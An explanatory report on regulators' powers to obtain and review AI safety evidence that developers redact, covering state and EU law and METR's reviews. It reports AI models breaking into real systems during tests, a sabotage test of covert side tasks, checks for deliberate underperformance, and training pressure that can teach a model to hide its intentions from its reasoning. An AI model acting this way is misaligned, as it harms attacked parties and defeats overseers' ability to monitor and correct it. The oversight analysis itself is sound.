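# Regulatory review of AI safety evidence that developers withhold

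## What developers withhold and who may need to see it

In a regulatory review of withheld AI safety evidence, a public authority examines safety information that an AI developer has kept out of its public reports. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hold most of that information. They run many of the safety tests on their own models, write up the results and choose what to publish. Withheld evidence is safety information that a developer keeps from the public, the regulator, or both.

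Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. If both points hold, someone other than the developer has to read the material and keep it from people who would copy it or use it to do harm. Companies already give financial auditors and prospective buyers similar confidential access.

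### The evidence a developer holds

Regulators usually first see a developer's risk report, which describes the dangers of its models, the tests it ran, the safeguards in place and its conclusion about the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing such a report every three to six months. Anthropic's February 2026 report is more than 100 pages long. One entry in its table of contents reads only "Appendix redacted", so readers cannot tell even what the appendix was about.

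Beneath the report lie test results. For its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a test called SHADE-Arena to measure how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. The model did significantly better at this than its predecessors, a result that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had given it the unredacted report to review.)

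A test result summarises transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model received, wrote and did during a test. One transcript shows the model Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a hacking exercise that should have had no internet connection. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. The company's account of the same run changed within months, which is a fair reason for a regulator to want transcripts as well as the developer's description of them.

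Developers also hold details of training and safeguards. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list model architecture, computing power, data collection and reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour during training) as development details, and alignment techniques and monitoring procedures as safeguards. They propose that development details go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that share their own. They concede that the line between development details and safeguards is blurry. A technique for making a model behave well, for example, is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the product.

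Incident records cover harms, near misses and failed safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

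### Grounds for withholding

A secrecy claim is a developer's stated reason for not disclosing a passage. The five most important grounds are trade secrets, misuse, cybersecurity, personal data and legal privilege. Each protects different people from different harms, so a regulator who treats them all alike as "confidential" will misjudge some claims.

According to Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, information must meet two requirements to be a trade secret under US law. First, the firm must keep it secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality obligations, and the public must not already know it. Second, it must have commercial value that depends on its secrecy, so that a competitor who learned it would undermine that value. The details vary between federal, state and common-law doctrines.

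Almost anything can meet those requirements. Hattingh's examples for an AI company include architecture, training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), computing resources, research ideas and business strategy. Knowledge of what does not work can count, since a rival who has it can skip the failed experiments. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved some capability may be a trade secret, which is a problem because risk reports are supposed to cover dangerous capabilities. Safety tests can also qualify. Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient testing procedure that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer might then redact the whole procedure and still comply with a disclosure law that exempts trade secrets. Since it often takes a court case to confirm that something is a trade secret, developers have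 an incentive to claim doubtful ones in the meantime.

Withholding evidence to prevent misuse differs from withholding it to protect trade secrets. Suppose a test record contains a model's correct answer to a question about growing a dangerous pathogen, along with the wording that got the question past the filters. That passage should stay unpublished even if it has no commercial value. A developer can give up its own trade secrets, but its consent doesn't make the pathogen passage safe to publish. A passage about the cost of a training run, by contrast, may be very valuable to a rival but of no use to a terrorist, and one can at least argue that the public's interest in safety should sometimes outweigh the developer's interest in secrecy.

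Confidentiality claims based on cybersecurity protect the developer's own systems and, through them, everyone else. A description of how a company guards its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) might show an attacker where to start. Some of these claims weaken over time. A developer has less reason to hide a description of a gap in its monitoring once it has closed the gap, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous.

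Evidence withheld because it contains personal data is usually the easiest to deal with. A transcript may include a user's private conversation, or an incident record may name the contractor who made the mistake. The developer can remove the identifying details, and the regulator loses little unless it wants to interview the person.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, such as a memo from counsel on whether an incident exposes the company to lawsuits. It generally does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer's log does not become privileged because somebody forwarded it to the legal department. Privilege is also the ground most likely to keep material from the regulator. The other four are mainly reasons against publication, and are much weaker reasons to withhold a document from an official who can store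 it safely. Anthropic's policy does not list privilege by name among its reasons for redaction. The closest provision is a footnote in which Anthropic reserves the right to withhold information even from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects this to be uncommon.

Anthropic's list also includes legal compliance as a ground for withholding, which covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. The contracts deserve some suspicion, since a developer can create such an obligation by signing one.

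Redactions do not always fit their labels. The public version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that some information from one of them could have been published with little harm. A regulator therefore has to assess secrecy claims passage by passage, and sometimes sentence by sentence.

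### Two kinds of missing evidence

People who complain that a developer is hiding safety evidence may mean that the public lacks it or that the regulator does. If only the public lacks it, the regulator can still check the developer's safety conclusion, and the open question is how much everyone else may read. If the regulator lacks the evidence too, or has only a summary, it has to take the developer's conclusion partly on trust. Publishing more of the developer's report may not fix this, because the missing material may never have been in it.

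METR's review is a rough model of the former situation, though METR is a private reviewer that works by agreement and has no regulatory powers. METR read the five redacted passages and stated that they had no large influence on its conclusions. A member of the public who trusts METR learns something useful from that statement without seeing the passages.

US Representative Greg Casar wrote a letter about incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. This is only Casar's side of the dispute, and a regulator with statutory powers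 might have obtained more information. Still, one of his unanswered questions was whether the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed were the only ones, and Anthropic has since reported a fourth.

Counting redactions will not tell a regulator how much a developer has withheld. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably scores lower on the test than reported. METR says it learned this outside the risk report. A reader who recovered all five redacted passages would still not have known about these problems, and nothing in the report showed that the information was missing.

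### Ways of showing evidence to some people and not others

The full version of a document is the text as the developer wrote it. The public version is a redacted or summarized version that anyone may read. Several arrangements fall between the two, and each lets different people see different things.

Redaction removes a passage from a document and marks the gap, so the public can read the surrounding text and see that something is missing. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. A redaction matters most if it is material, meaning that its content would change a reader's view of the safety conclusion, and a single material redaction may damage a report more than forty trivial ones.

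A summary replaces the original with a shorter account of what the summariser chose to include. Unlike a redaction, which leaves a visible gap, it does not show readers where material has been removed. It can still be better than omitting the material entirely. According to The Next Web, Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August 2026 report, although a review it had commissioned from its own model, Claude, concluded that an abstracted version could have been published. A model's review of its maker's report is odd evidence, but publishing an abstracted version is a real option.

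In closed review, which courts call in camera review, the decision-maker or people it appoints inspect the full version without passing it to anyone else. The public learns only what the reviewers later decide to say. The regulator may bring in an independent expert from outside both the regulator and the developer, who examines the evidence under a duty of confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should read the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

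A confidentiality ring is a named group of outside lawyers and experts who may read confidential documents but may not pass them to their client. It is useful when another party, such as a competitor or a complainant, has a stake in the decision and needs someone to challenge the evidence for it. A ring works fairly well for trade secrets, because the danger is that a competitor will read them, but it works badly for the pathogen passage, because every additional reader adds some risk, whoever the client is.

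### An invented case

In an invented case, a developer files a 100-page risk report with a regulator and publishes the same text. (The length is realistic, though perhaps a little short, since SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts Anthropic's August report at 186 pages.) The report concludes that the developer's newest model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. The developer labels most of the report's 40 redactions as trade secrets and cites the other grounds for the rest.

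The developer also holds an evidence register, which it describes as a complete list of existing tests, transcripts and reports, including any that no outsider has seen. The register lists 2,000 test transcripts, which the report presents only as summary results. Reading them all at fifteen minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks.

At the start, then, the regulator is no better informed than a newspaper reader. It lacks the 40 passages and it lacks the transcripts. Its review runs in this order:

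1. Use its legal powers to obtain the full version, the register and the transcripts it needs.
2. Test the developer's reason for each of the 40 redactions.
3. Inspect the full version in closed review, with an independent expert where its own staff lack the knowledge.
4. Check that the evidence is complete and authentic, which includes comparing the report with the register and the register with what the developer actually ran.
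5. Decide what to conclude where the developer offers only a summary, or refuses.
6. Decide whether safety justifies releasing any passage that really is a trade secret, given that the constitution may protect it as property.
7. Write the public summary, or a new public version with fewer redactions.

Fair treatment of the developer matters at every step. Before publication, the developer needs to know what the regulator proposes to release and have a chance to object, because a passage cannot become secret again once it is published.

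## Legal powers to obtain the full evidence

The regulator in the invented case has a report with 40 gaps and none of the transcripts. How much of the missing evidence it can get depends mostly on where it is. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to publish safety documents, allow them to redact those documents, and require them to keep the text they removed. None of the three states expressly entitles officials to read that text. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer and, if those are not enough, access to the model.

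### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most heavily to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. California requires only summaries of the assessments, so a developer that published the 100-page report in the invented case would be exceeding the requirement.

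Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer also gives California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn about risks that the public never hears of. But the developer writes the summary, and no clause lets the Office demand the full assessment. A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, but the reporting form requires little more than the date and a short, plain description.

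A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the California Legislature gave that office no express right to see redacted text. The attorney general might get the text by other means, such as an investigative subpoena, which California law allows the heads of state departments to issue, or discovery once a lawsuit has begun. A developer can challenge either in court, and SB 53 sets no deadline for handing anything over. Still, the five-year rule would have little purpose if no one expected officials to seek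 the text.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. These violations don't include destroying the full version of a document early. They also don't include refusing to show the full version, because the law creates no duty to show it. The attorney general could argue that a report with unnecessary redactions is not a compliant document, but would probably need the redacted text to win.

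Regulators may get evidence faster from an employee than through a subpoena, but only if an employee comes forward. Developers cannot use contracts or policies to stop staff who handle critical safety risks from giving information to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The right to redact and the duty to retain apply only to published documents. They do not cover a test transcript that was never included in one, so California's retention rule would not stop the developer in the invented case from deleting all 2,000 transcripts.

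### New York

New York nearly adopted much stronger rules. According to the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 would have required large developers to show the attorney general their unredacted safety protocols on request. Developers would also have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. A regulator with access to both the protocol and the records could have read the redacted passages and checked the tests behind them.

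Neither duty survived the March 2026 amendment. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amendment containing those changes. The New York State Senate's text of *A. 9449* shows that the amendment replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's law. The grounds for redaction and the five-year retention rule are the same. Developers send quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

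Some differences favour the regulator. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they need the office's agreement to change the schedule for their summaries. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include whatever information the office requires, although the items the law lists mostly concern ownership and contact details.

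The office can also make rules. The New York State Senate text allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. It could perhaps use this power to ask for full versions. A developer would surely argue that the legislature had just deleted a right of that kind and that an agency cannot restore it by rule. That argument has some merit, but the words "additional reporting" are broad, and it isn't obvious who would win.

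### Illinois

Illinois's law, SB 315, gives the full version to an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. An earlier version of California's bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030 and given the attorney general a high-level summary of each, but lawmakers removed the audits before the bill passed. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audits begin a year later.

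The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may forbid note-taking and copying. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result.

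The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's main section, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. But that section requires redactions to be necessary, so an auditor could reasonably treat checking the 40 redactions as part of the audit and report any that seemed unjustified, although the law does not say so explicitly.

State officials see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions". Yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit reports and auditor's working papers that the agency or the attorney general might hold. So the drafters expected that officials might hold these documents,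 but included no clause entitling officials to ask for them. The developer must keep its own unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Failing to have the audit done is a violation, and fines match New York's.

### The European Union

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers, and it usually starts with Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, this article lets the Commission require a developer to provide documentation and any other information needed to demonstrate compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the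 invented case, the Commission could request the full version, the evidence register and the transcripts it needs. If the developer sent the same 100 pages with the same 40 gaps, it would have difficulty claiming that its answer was complete.

The AI Office receives some material without requesting it, because most of the leading developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give the Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. They also report serious incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The final incident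 report has to include a root cause analysis, and signatories keep the documentation for at least five years.

A developer can decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that such a developer may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less about what the developer is doing.

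*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. The Commission may request access to the model through an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, but it doesn't have to, so a developer cannot use the dialogue to delay the evaluation.

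The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, fills in what access means. Article 2 lists several forms:

- **API access** lets the Commission question the model much as a customer would, possibly through the developer's filters.
- **Internal access** is not defined, but presumably means the tools and model versions that the developer's own staff use.
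- **Source code** shows how the developer built the software around the model, including its safeguards.
- **Model weights** would let the Commission run the model without the developer's filters, or train it further to see how easily its safety behaviour comes off.
- **Hosting infrastructure** is the computer system on which the model runs.
- **Access to the system's state** lets an evaluator inspect and change what is going on inside the system during a conversation with the model.

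Access may include, but isn't limited to, every level that the developer gives its employees. If some engineers can talk to a version with no filters, the Commission can ask to do so too. Its decision may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a regulator repeating 2,000 tests through a slow connection might never finish. The developer must also remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. But the access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would struggle to justify taking the weights to check a fact that it could find in a document.

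Article 2 also allows the European Commission to make the developer switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access. This is presumably because a developer that could read the Commission's questions would know what the Commission was looking for, and could adjust the model or its filters before the next round. But companies also use logs to detect theft of model weights, so an unlogged route to the weights creates a security risk. The Regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission might do better to keep its own log and leave the developer's general security monitoring running.

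Even with the deepest access, which includes the model's weights, the Commission can rerun a developer's test but cannot see what happened when the developer ran it. The results may differ because models often give different answers to the same prompt, and the developer may have retrained the model since. The original transcripts are still the best evidence of the original tests, and the Commission would normally have to request them under Article 91.

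A developer that refuses a request, or answers it incompletely, risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, a few hundred times the most California can seek for one violation. In urgent cases, Article 5 of the Regulation lets the European Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

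The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from its end. Each request for information or for access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years (longer if a court case suspends it). An investigation can therefore outlast the five years for which signatories to the Code must keep their incident records, so the Commission has good reason to ask for those records early. The Regulation also has rules on outside experts (Articles 3 and 4), the developer's right to reply and see the file (Articles 7 and 8) and claims of confidentiality (Article 9).

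| Regime | What the developer files with the authority | What it may redact | Can the regulator get the full version? | How long the developer keeps it | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | In published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | No express right | Five years | None specific to the full version; up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, file or report |
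| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Same grounds as California | No express right; the office might try to add one by rule | Five years | None specific to the full version; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Same grounds as California | The auditor can; officials have no express right | Five years; for the audit report, the model's time in use plus five years | None specific to the full version; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million, including for having no audit |
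| EU, AI Act | Code signatories: safety framework, model reports and incident reports; others: whatever the Commission requests | Code signatories: only what national security law requires | Yes, by request under Article 91, with access to the model under Article 92 | Code signatories: at least five years for incident records | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

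### The Commission's first requests

At the end of July 2026, days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic and OpenAI were explaining how their models came to hack other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported Commission officials as saying that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, and that they would see whether to follow up "more formally".

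The Commission sent the first binding requests on 29 August, in two sets. Mondaq describes one set as covering safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

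Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) differs from Mondaq's account. It reports that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. One of the two accounts probably applies the number to the wrong group. Mondaq's is slightly more believable because it is more specific about why those companies received requests. Arab 48 adds that a request does not in itself establish an infringement.

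In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office had asked them about incidents their agents caused, and about safety, external evaluation and monitoring. The last three subjects match those of the August safety requests, so these may be the same requests, with two recipients now named. None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission seems to have relied only on documents so far.

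The investigation also raises the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over them. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to a legal fight. If the companies won, the Commission could lose its power to demand evidence about some of the most alarming incidents, which happened during tests.

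### Whether Article 78 favours companies

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities to keep what they learn confidential, and critics worry that this gives developers an excuse to withhold information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) accepts that the article protects legitimate trade secrets, but warns that companies can claim too much, for instance by calling a system's basic functions proprietary, and so obstruct the transparency duties for high-risk AI systems in Articles 13 to 15. A developer of general-purpose models that wants to keep its 40 redactions has the same incentive to claim too much.

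The wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives developers no right to refuse a request for evidence. It requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect information "obtained in carrying out their tasks", so it governs what they do with evidence once they have it. Article 78 names source code as something the authorities must protect, and Article 92 names it as something the Commission may request. These provisions are consistent only if the Commission can read secrets and must then keep them confidential.

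Article 78 also protects more than trade secrets. Its list, as reproduced by activemind.legal, includes the effective implementation of the Act, "in particular for the purposes of inspections, investigations or audits". The European Commission's text of *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the idea. Article 78 therefore protects the very investigations that a developer might cite it to obstruct. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see this as part of the Act's design, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

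The objection is partly right in two respects. First, Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, so a developer can dispute how much the Commission asks for. It might well argue that the Commission doesn't need all 2,000 transcripts. The Commission could avoid most of that argument by asking for the register first, choosing a sample from it, and explaining why it wants more if the sample looks bad. Second, Article 78 does keep secrets from the public, with an exception that refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which among other things protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Critics who want the public to see more therefore have a fair complaint, but developers have little basis for using the article against the AI Office.

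### Access by agreement

Earlier in 2026, before it could enforce any of this, the Commission relied on developers to offer access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly, although it is a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require access.

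So a body with no legal powers gained access before the Commission, which was about to have such powers but could not yet use them. The case therefore doesn't show that legal powers are unimportant. Voluntary agreements can be quick, and they may give evaluators deep access to a system without a dispute over every request. But the company decides who gets access, to which model and on what terms, as Representative Casar found when he asked Anthropic for its logs. The White House Accord of September 2026, which the US president and six technology companies signed, is also voluntary, so it adds no power to compel a reluctant developer.

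A regulator with legal powers can still accept an invitation, and probably should when it needs to look at a model within days. But it has to avoid terms that would stop it from making a binding request later or using what it has seen.

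## Testing the developer's reasons for secrecy

Once the regulator in the invented case has the full version, it can compare the 40 hidden passages with the developer's reasons for removing them. Some of those reasons will be good, and the regulator has to work out which, even though the developer knows far more about what is secret and what a rival would find useful.

### Why developers claim too much

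The legal definition of a trade secret is very broad, and a company can easily claim trade secrecy when nobody tests the claim. Hattingh points out that companies in other industries have claimed it for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that US courts use in sentencing. He argues that without a way to test such claims, the law in effect presumes that every redaction is valid.

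Developers can claim secrecy for too much material while acting in good faith. The employee who prepares the public version may get the blame if she leaves in a sentence that helps a competitor, but she will hear no complaints if she removes a harmless one, because nobody outside the company knows what it said. A careful employee will therefore remove too much, even when the company has nothing embarrassing to hide.

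Nobody seems to have counted how often AI developers claim more secrecy than they can justify, but there are figures for chemical companies. Companies that file information with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) can mark parts of it as confidential, and the agency has to review many of those claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between June 2016 and 1 April 2025. The agency had decided 10,693 of these cases. It approved all the claims under review in 6,483, denied all of them in 3,042, and split its decision in 1,168. EPA therefore denied at least some claims in 39% of decided cases. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases.

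The 39% figure doesn't measure dishonesty, because a company can lose a secrecy claim by explaining it badly. The figure also doesn't apply directly to AI. Chemical companies knew that the agency might check their claims, whereas no US state routinely checks AI developers' claims, which suggests that AI developers overclaim more. But an unpublished training method may be worth more than the average fact in a chemical filing.

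### Going through the redactions one by one

A regulator can't do much with a general statement that a report contains confidential business information. It needs a separate entry for each redaction, in which the developer does five things:

1. Mark where the redaction is and how much text it covers.
2. State the ground for it, such as trade secrecy or misuse.
3. Describe what it removed, without giving the content away.
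4. Show that the information is in fact secret.
5. Explain what harm would follow from disclosure, and who would cause it.

Suppose redaction 12 in the invented case hides a single number on page 34, the ratio of the computing power used to train the new model to that used for its predecessor. The developer can complete the first three steps in a few minutes. For the fourth, it might show that only 60 employees can open the file containing the number, and that it has never given the number to investors or the press. The regulator should also do its own search for public mentions of the number, because companies sometimes forget what their staff have said at conferences.

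The fifth step tends to expose weak claims. A developer that answers "Disclosure would harm our competitive position" is only restating its claim. A better answer would be that a rival who knew the ratio could estimate how much of the model's improvement came from more computing power and how much from better methods, and then decide where to spend its own money. The regulator can test that answer by checking, for example, whether outside researchers have already published a close estimate of the ratio. If they have, disclosure would do less harm than the developer says.

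What the developer has to prove depends on its reason for secrecy. For a passage about growing a pathogen, the developer should explain what a malicious reader could do with it that they couldn't do with textbooks and published papers. In a close case, the regulator should probably accept a claim that disclosure would enable misuse, because wrongly rejecting it could lead to deaths. Wrongly disclosing a trade secret is also irreversible, but it mostly costs the company money.

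A developer may have a valid reason for secrecy but withhold more text than that reason justifies. If only a ratio is secret, the developer can remove the number and leave the rest of the sentence. It might object that several passages are harmless separately but would together let a rival reconstruct something valuable. This is sometimes true, but the developer should then identify the passages and explain what a rival could infer from them. Otherwise it could use the same argument to withhold anything.

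### Courts, chemicals and the Commission's file

US courts have required similar itemisation since 1973. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a law professor named Robert Vaughn used the Freedom of Information Act to request government evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused, giving only general reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington saw that Vaughn could not argue effectively about documents he had never read, and that a judge who read them alone would have no opposing party to point out weak claims. It required the government to justify its withholding in detail and provide an index, now called a Vaughn index, that connected each withheld part to the exemption claimed for it.

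A Vaughn index helps people who cannot see the withheld documents, but the AI regulator needs one even though it can see them, because it cannot learn from reading a passage who else knows the contents or what a competitor would pay for them. Publishing a less detailed copy would also let outsiders help. For example, a researcher might recognise a supposedly secret test as one that a university described years ago.

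In the chemicals system, the agency also rules on confidentiality claims itself. If a chemical has been offered for sale, the law gives EPA 90 days to rule on a claim that its identity is confidential. EPA must also review a representative sample of at least a quarter of most other claims. When it denies a claim, it has to give written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal district court.

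Most of the claims also expire after ten years unless the company makes and justifies them again, according to *EPA Intends to Notify Companies Beginning in Spring 2026* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The first ones came due in summer 2026, and EPA (2026) published a list of those expiring between 22 June and 31 July. A company that wants an extension must apply at least 30 days before its claim expires. Ten years would be far too long for most AI trade secrets, since few competitors today would pay for the training details of a model from 2016. A regulator could ask developers to renew those claims every year or two, though an expiry date makes little sense for pathogen instructions.

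The European Commission can demand similar itemisation under Article 9 of Regulation 2026/1755. Article 9(3) lets it require whoever produced a document to identify the parts they consider confidential and the people or companies whose confidentiality is at stake. Under Article 9(4), it can set a deadline for the producer to justify each claim, supply a clearly redacted version and briefly describe each piece of redacted information. If the producer doesn't comply, Article 9(5) lets the Commission treat the information as not confidential, although it must still give notice before disclosing anything.

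Article 9(5) gives developers an incentive to justify secrecy, which they usually lack. A developer that gives the Commission no reason can lose its claim without a court case, whereas in California a developer that gives a poor reason for a redaction keeps the redaction unless the attorney general takes it to court.

But Article 9 applies to documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings that may end in a fine. It governs who may see what in the Commission's file, such as when the accused developer's lawyers want to read a rival's evidence, and what the Commission leaves out of a published decision. It doesn't cover redactions that a developer makes in its own published report. The Commission could use the same method to review such a report, but it could not rely on Article 9 to make the developer restore a passage.

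### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

In 2025 Anthropic let an outside organisation, METR, judge its redactions to a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

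On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the full report with the proposed redactions and replacement text, which let METR compare the original with what the public would read. Anthropic also shared an unredacted draft of its internal review of the report, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for dangerous autonomy.

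METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment depended on, such as that the model had never been caught deliberately underperforming in tests. After reading the answers, it asked for more detail on five subjects. One was Anthropic's initial indication that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may simply learn not to write them down. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR might well have missed this problem if it had only checked the redactions.

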